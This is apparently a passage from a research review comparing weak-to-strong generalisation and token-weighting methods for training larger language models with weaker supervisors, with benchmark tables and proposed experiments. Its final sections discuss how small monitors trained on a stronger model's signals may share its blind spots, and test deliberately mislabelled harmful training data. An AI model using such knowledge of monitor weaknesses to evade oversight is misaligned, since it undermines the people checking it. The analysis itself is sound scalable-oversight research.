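In the main test, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct supervised Qwen2-7B-Instruct. DPO had raised the small model's Arena-Hard score only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the change DPO made in the small model to the large one raised the large model's Arena-Hard score from 39.7% to 49.6%, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.7% to 47.0%. Applying DPO directly to the large model left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged, at 39.3%, and raised its AlpacaEval win rate to 32.1%. Using a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters still raised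 the large model's Arena-Hard score to 45.0%, even though DPO had not improved the weak model itself.

Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the large model gains so much more than the small one. Part of the reason may be the constant $\gamma$, which they found worked best at values below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the strong model's log-probability changes twice as much as the weak model's.

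PGR would be useless here because the large model was already far better than its supervisor before any further training. With the weak model's 4.0% as the floor and the 39.3% from DPO on the large model as the ceiling, the result of 49.6% gives a PGR of 1.29, but the large model would have had a PGR of 1.01 without further training. PGR makes sense only when the student cannot demonstrate its ability before learning from the supervisor.

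### Contrastive answers from a weak model

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), the weak model passes on complete answers. To write them, it uses contrastive decoding, which chooses each token partly by how much more likely DPO has made it. The score of a candidate token is

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{before}}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{after}}.$$

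Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary text generation, and lower values favour the tokens that DPO promoted. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. A cut-off excludes tokens to which the weak model gives a very low probability, since these can have a large ratio and still make no sense.

The strong model first learns to imitate the weak model's answers. It then writes its own answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the weak model's answer in every pair. The method assumes that the weak model's answer is better because of how it was written, without anyone comparing the two.

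| Weak model | Strong model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%), before and after | Arena-Hard (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 61.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | 28.1 → 38.3 | 25.2 → 43.3 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers from the same weak models after DPO raised length-controlled win rates by less than a point, so the contrast between the two versions matters a great deal.

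However, these supervisors were not weaker than their students were at the start. After DPO, the small Llama model outscored the untrained large one on every benchmark, with a length-controlled win rate of 31.4% against 28.1%, and the small Qwen model outscored its untrained large counterpart on Arena-Hard. The students did still end up well above their supervisors.

The same experiments cast doubt on WSPO. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate from 32.3% to 18.6% and Llama-3-8B's from 28.1% to 17.3%, whereas Zhu and colleagues reported a 16-point gain for a similar Qwen model. WSPO may have been tuned less carefully here because it was a rival method, but a difference this large suggests it is at least easy to get wrong.

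### A reward for each token the student considers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Direct On-Policy Distillation, the most recent of the three methods, which passes on a reward for individual tokens. The weak model first goes through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The strong model then writes its own solutions, whose answers don't need to be checked. At each position, the versions of the weak model from before and after reinforcement learning both assign probabilities to the tokens the strong model is most likely to write next. Each token's reward is the log-probability ratio between the two versions, the same kind of score that ADPA uses to pass preferences from a large model to a small one. Training shifts the strong model towards tokens with high rewards,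 with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.5% before reinforcement learning and 51.3% after.

| Strong model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 |

All three also improved on the 2025 competition. The last two were better than the weak model from the start, so they are the real test of whether a weaker model can improve a stronger one. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate the weak model's final probabilities instead of passing on the change, its score fell to about 50%, close to the weak model's own.

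The method also uses less compute than training the larger model directly. Reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's change to the larger one took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs, and the result was better than training the larger model directly for the same number of steps.

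The reward is reliable only where the weak model provides a useful signal about the text. In one comparison, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution gave an average score of 48.8%, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suspect that text late in a long solution is unlike anything the small models would generate, so the difference between them is large but mostly noise.

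This experiment used no preference pairs. The equation behind DPO connects it to preference training by letting the log-probability ratio stand in for the reward. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, notes that this substitution holds only if the weak model has reached the ideal solution of its own training, which no real model does exactly. In principle, the weak model could learn from preference pairs instead of mathematics problems without changing the rest of the method. The weak and strong models would still need compatible tokens. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026), which builds on the same difference between two weak models, assumes a shared vocabulary when it writes the ideal strong model as a single formula.

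## How does passing attention between models differ from weak-to-strong generalisation?

Training the Instruct model on the SFT model's attention resembled weak-to-strong generalisation in that a weaker model guided a stronger one, and the stronger one ended up performing far better than the weaker one. However, the SFT model did not label which answers were better, and most of the other differences between the two methods follow from that.

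| | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Exchange of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the labels? | The weaker model | GPT-4 for the SFT model's data, PairRM for the Instruct model's |
| What does the supervising model supply? | A label for each example | A weight for each token in answers that already have labels |
| Which model is stronger? | Always the trained model | The trained model in one direction, the supervising model in the other |
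| What is the baseline? | The supervisor's own score, with a ceiling from true labels | The same model trained with uniform weights |
| What counts as success? | Beating the supervisor and approaching the ceiling | Beating uniform weighting |
| What does it ask about oversight? | Can people who make mistakes train a system more capable than they are? | Once someone has picked the better answer, can another model show which words to learn from? |

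### The labels came from elsewhere

Burns and colleagues treat weak-to-strong learning as a special case of weakly supervised learning, in which a model trains on unreliable labels and has to overcome the errors without knowing which labels are wrong. Exchanging attention between models doesn't pose this problem. GPT-4 and PairRM probably mislabelled some pairs too, but the labels stayed the same whichever model supplied the attention, so the results can't show that a model learned to overcome a weaker model's errors of judgement.

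Burns and colleagues also contrast their work with two earlier studies in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher, partly because those students had access to true labels. The exchange resembles those earlier studies, but uses labels from GPT-4 and PairRM in place of true ones.

Even with better evidence that the weaker model's attention still helped, this would not be a weak-to-strong result, because the stronger model can be trained without the weaker one. Without the weaker model, the student in Burns and colleagues' design has no labels to learn from. In the attention exchange, the Instruct model can still be trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, which raised its length-controlled win rate by about as much as training with the SFT model's attention did.

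### Why PGR has no meaning here

PGR compares three scores on one task: the weak supervisor's, the student's, and that of a strong model trained on true labels. The attention exchange provides no usable version of any of them. The SFT model supplied attention over words, but nobody has scored how well it did that, and its AlpacaEval win rate measures how well it writes. The Instruct model learned from PairRM's labels, so it was not the SFT model's student in this sense. The third score would require a run that replaced the weak labels with true ones, but all the runs on the Instruct model used the same labels.

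The formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't suit these results. If the supervisor's score is the untrained SFT model's 9.2% and the ceiling is the Instruct model's 49.0% with DPO, the Instruct model trained on the SFT model's attention has a PGR of 0.99, which would suggest almost perfect recovery. But the untrained Instruct model already has a PGR of 0.61, and the DPO run has a PGR of exactly 1 without using the SFT model at all. If the ceiling is instead the run with the Instruct model's own attention, the 0.99 drops to 0.76, and there is no principled way to choose between the two ceilings.

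One might try to repair the measure by asking what share of the benefit of good weights the weaker model's weights recover:

$$\frac{\text{score with weaker attention}-\text{score with uniform weights}}{\text{score with own attention}-\text{score with uniform weights}}.$$

For the Instruct model, this ratio is −0.04 on length-controlled win rate, 0.57 on MT-Bench and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Both sources of attention left the model below DPO on Arena-Hard, so the 4.3 comes from dividing one drop in score by another and doesn't indicate an improvement. Plain differences from uniform weighting are a much safer measure.

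### Sorting the hard cases

Several methods fall between the two columns of the table above. A method can use good labels and still be weak-to-strong, since the weak supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned from true labels. It is better to classify a method by whether the trained model gets labels directly from a more reliable source, or gets only the signals the weaker model produces after learning from those labels.

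| Method | Source of the labels or target | Source of the weights | Do outside labels reach the trained model directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Weak model | None in the basic design | No |
| Confidence-weighted weak labels | Weak model | The same weak model, one weight per pair | No |
| WSPO | Change in the weak model's probabilities | None | No |
| Attention Based Credit, largest test | Smaller reward model's scores | The same reward model's attention | No |
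| SePO | GPT-4 | Small oracle | Yes |
| Exchange, with the SFT model's attention | PairRM | SFT model | Yes |

The name "weak-to-strong generalisation" fits SePO worst. Yang and colleagues present SePO as a new approach to it, but the larger model trains directly on GPT-4's labels, and the small oracle only selects tokens. They also use "weak" in a second sense, for training on the older, lower-quality HH-RLHF dataset, but people labelled that dataset, so its labels don't come from a weak model either.

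Afzali and colleagues, who use confidence-weighted labels from a weak model, write that their setting "fundamentally differs" from weak-to-strong generalisation because a weak model's supervision can be better than people's. But judged by where the labels come from, their method is the clearest example of weak-to-strong generalisation in the table after Burns and colleagues' original. The difference they describe is in purpose. Burns and colleagues use a weak model to stand in for people in an experiment, while Afzali and colleagues use one to replace people because it is cheaper.

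WSPO passes the test, because the large model learns only from how training changed the small one. The method normally uses the preferred answers, which could still leak some label information, but Zhu and colleagues report that it also works on rejected answers. One of their smaller experiments has close to a proper ceiling. They rewarded summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, a rule that a program can check exactly, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on that reward. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the change in the small one kept to the range about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward itself. However, length is a very simple preference, and the small model had already learned it well.

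Attention Based Credit is harder to classify. In Chan and colleagues' largest test, a smaller model supplied both the score for each answer and the attention that divided it among the tokens. This resembles weak-to-strong supervision, but so does any training against a reward model smaller than the model it trains. The score matters more than the attention. *SCAR* (2025), which proposes a rival way to divide the score, calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance but notes that Attention Based Credit preserves the optimal policy. In theory, then, the attention affects only how quickly training reaches that policy. AttentionPO has no such guarantee, because its weights change the implicit reward.

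### Should the definition be broader?

The best argument for a broader definition is that Burns and colleagues ask the general question of how a weak supervisor can oversee a much smarter model, and use weak labels only as a simple way to study it. Human overseers can do more than pick the better answer. For example, they can underline a wrong sentence, and *SCAR* cites earlier work in which marking parts of an answer this way gave better results than judging it only as a whole. If Yang and colleagues are right that picking useful tokens takes less ability than judging the answer, a supervisor too weak to label answers could still help by picking tokens.

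Many researchers already use the term broadly. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* lists preference optimisation, mathematical reasoning and search guided by a weak model as kinds of weak-to-strong generalisation. Others use it narrowly. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) defines the weak model as the one that generates the labels and the strong model as the one trained on them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts with the same three models as Burns and colleagues.

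The broad sense makes success too easy, because a strong model trained on good labels will usually beat a weak one whatever the weak one contributes. SePO's smallest oracle removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of GPT-4's labels, yet the 6.9-billion-parameter model it guided almost certainly still wrote better answers than a 70-million-parameter model could. The broad sense would count this as weak-to-strong generalisation. It also assumes that reliable labels are available, when the original problem is that nobody can supply them.

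It seems best to call the wider family of methods weak-to-strong supervision, and to keep "generalisation" for cases where the trained model overcomes errors in what the weaker model taught it. Passing attention from the weaker model to the stronger one then belongs to the wider family, while passing it from the stronger to the weaker belongs to neither category.

### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment could combine the two lines of research by varying the source of the labels and the source of the token weights separately. *Trust Functions* (2026) comes close to this. It uses functions learned over internal activations to choose which of a weak model's labels to use, but this internal signal filters whole labels instead of weighting tokens.

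The experiment needs one trained model, one set of answer pairs, and a weak and a strong supervising model.

| | Token weights from the weak model | Token weights from the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the weak model | The weak model does both jobs | A weak judge picks the answer, and a strong model picks the words |
| Labels from the strong model | Closest to SePO and to the exchange with weaker attention | The strong model does both jobs |

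The pairs should have true labels that the researchers hold back, such as labels from a program that checks the answers. Adding a row for true labels and a column for uniform weights makes nine conditions, or 27 training runs if each is run three times. This is feasible because Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with two A100 GPUs, and their judge already produces a verdict in the same pass as the attention, so its labels would need no extra computation.

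If the weak model is also evaluated on the final test, one can compute the performance gap recovered (PGR) separately for each weighting. The ceiling is the run with true labels and the same weighting. The trained model should start as a raw pretrained model, so that it doesn't outperform its supervisor before this training begins.

The weak and strong labellers should differ in measured accuracy, because size is a poor guide to accuracy. In Afzali and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter labeller agreed with people on 65.7% of pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter one on 62.5%. The training method made a bigger difference. Averaged over two small models on dialogue data, agreement was 64.8% when the models were trained to score answers and 53.8% when they were trained with DPO.

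If only the label source affected the results, token weights would be a refinement for people who already have good labels, and the exchange would have little bearing on weak-to-strong generalisation. If only the weight source affected them, a weak judge would be good enough as long as a strong model chose the words to learn from. If neither did, it would more likely be because the two supervising models were too similar than because supervision doesn't matter.

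A simple calculation suggests that good labels and good weights should make each other more valuable. A wrong label reverses the push on every token, so good weights then do extra damage by concentrating the reversed push on the most important words. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels is correct, the errors are unrelated to the weights, and a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good. The average improvement from an answer is then

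$$(2p-1)\,|y|\,\big(\bar u+\rho\,\sigma_\omega\,\sigma_u\big),$$

which is the earlier formula for correct labels multiplied by $2p-1$. If good weights raise the improvement by 45%, they add 0.36 units when 90% of the labels are correct (from 0.80 to 1.16) but only 0.135 when 65% are (from 0.30 to 0.435).

The opposite pattern, in which strong weights help most when the labels are weak, would be the most useful for oversight. It could occur if the weak judge's mistakes come from superficial features. For example, a judge that always prefers the politer answer teaches politeness consistently, while its effect on the substance of answers is closer to random and partly cancels out. Weights that favour substance would then reduce how much the trained model learns from the bias. *PORT* (2026) gives some theoretical support. It sets token weights from the ranking of token probabilities within a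 batch, and proves that under certain conditions this reduces the gradient bias caused by wrong labels.

Afzali and colleagues saw a similar benefit from weighting whole pairs. They deliberately mislabelled some harmful answers as preferred in the weak model's training data. As the share of these answers rose from 5% to 20%, the strong model's score on harmlessness prompts fell by 7.9 points when every pair counted equally and by 4.2 points when pairs were weighted by confidence. AttentionPO's weights can't discount a doubtful pair in this way.

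The usual measure of whether labels and weights interact adds the scores from two opposite corners of the table and subtracts the other two. In the two corners that are added, the same model supplies both the labels and the weights. A positive result could therefore mean that good weights need good labels, or that labels and weights work better when they come from the same model. Using two weak models of equal ability and two strong ones, with one of each pair supplying labels and the other supplying weights, would distinguish these explanations.

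### What this means for oversight

Passing attention from a strong model to a weak one could make small models cheaper to train well. In the exchange, the SFT model did better on most scores with the Instruct model's attention than with its own, and the labels already existed. The strong model needs two passes per pair, or about 122,000 passes for a dataset of 61,000 pairs. Developers could store the attention weights and reuse them for every small model with the same tokeniser.

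Better small models could help with oversight, for example as labellers or monitors. But a small model trained using the attention of the system it is supposed to check would not be independent of that system, because it might have learned to miss the same things.

None of this helps supervise the most capable model, because no stronger model exists to supply the attention. Developers could use the model's own attention, as AttentionPO normally does, but that gives the model some influence over what it learns from each correction. Using a weaker model's attention avoids this problem, but the results of exchanging attention between models give little reason to expect it to help. Both approaches still require someone to know which answer is better.

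Labelling gets harder for the weak model as the trained model changes. Afzali and colleagues also let a 3-billion-parameter model write new answers during training while their weak model labelled them. The larger model scored 55.1% on dialogue, compared with 85.3% when a separate reward model labelled the answers. Both labellers had about 0.5 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap. They attribute it to the difference between the new answers and those their weak model had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tackles a related mismatch by combining several weak models and adjusting how much each one counts while the strong model trains.

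Another way to train the most capable model is to work up to it in small steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. Burns and colleagues found that this helped with chess puzzles. In preliminary tests, it brought only small gains on language tasks and none on preference data.
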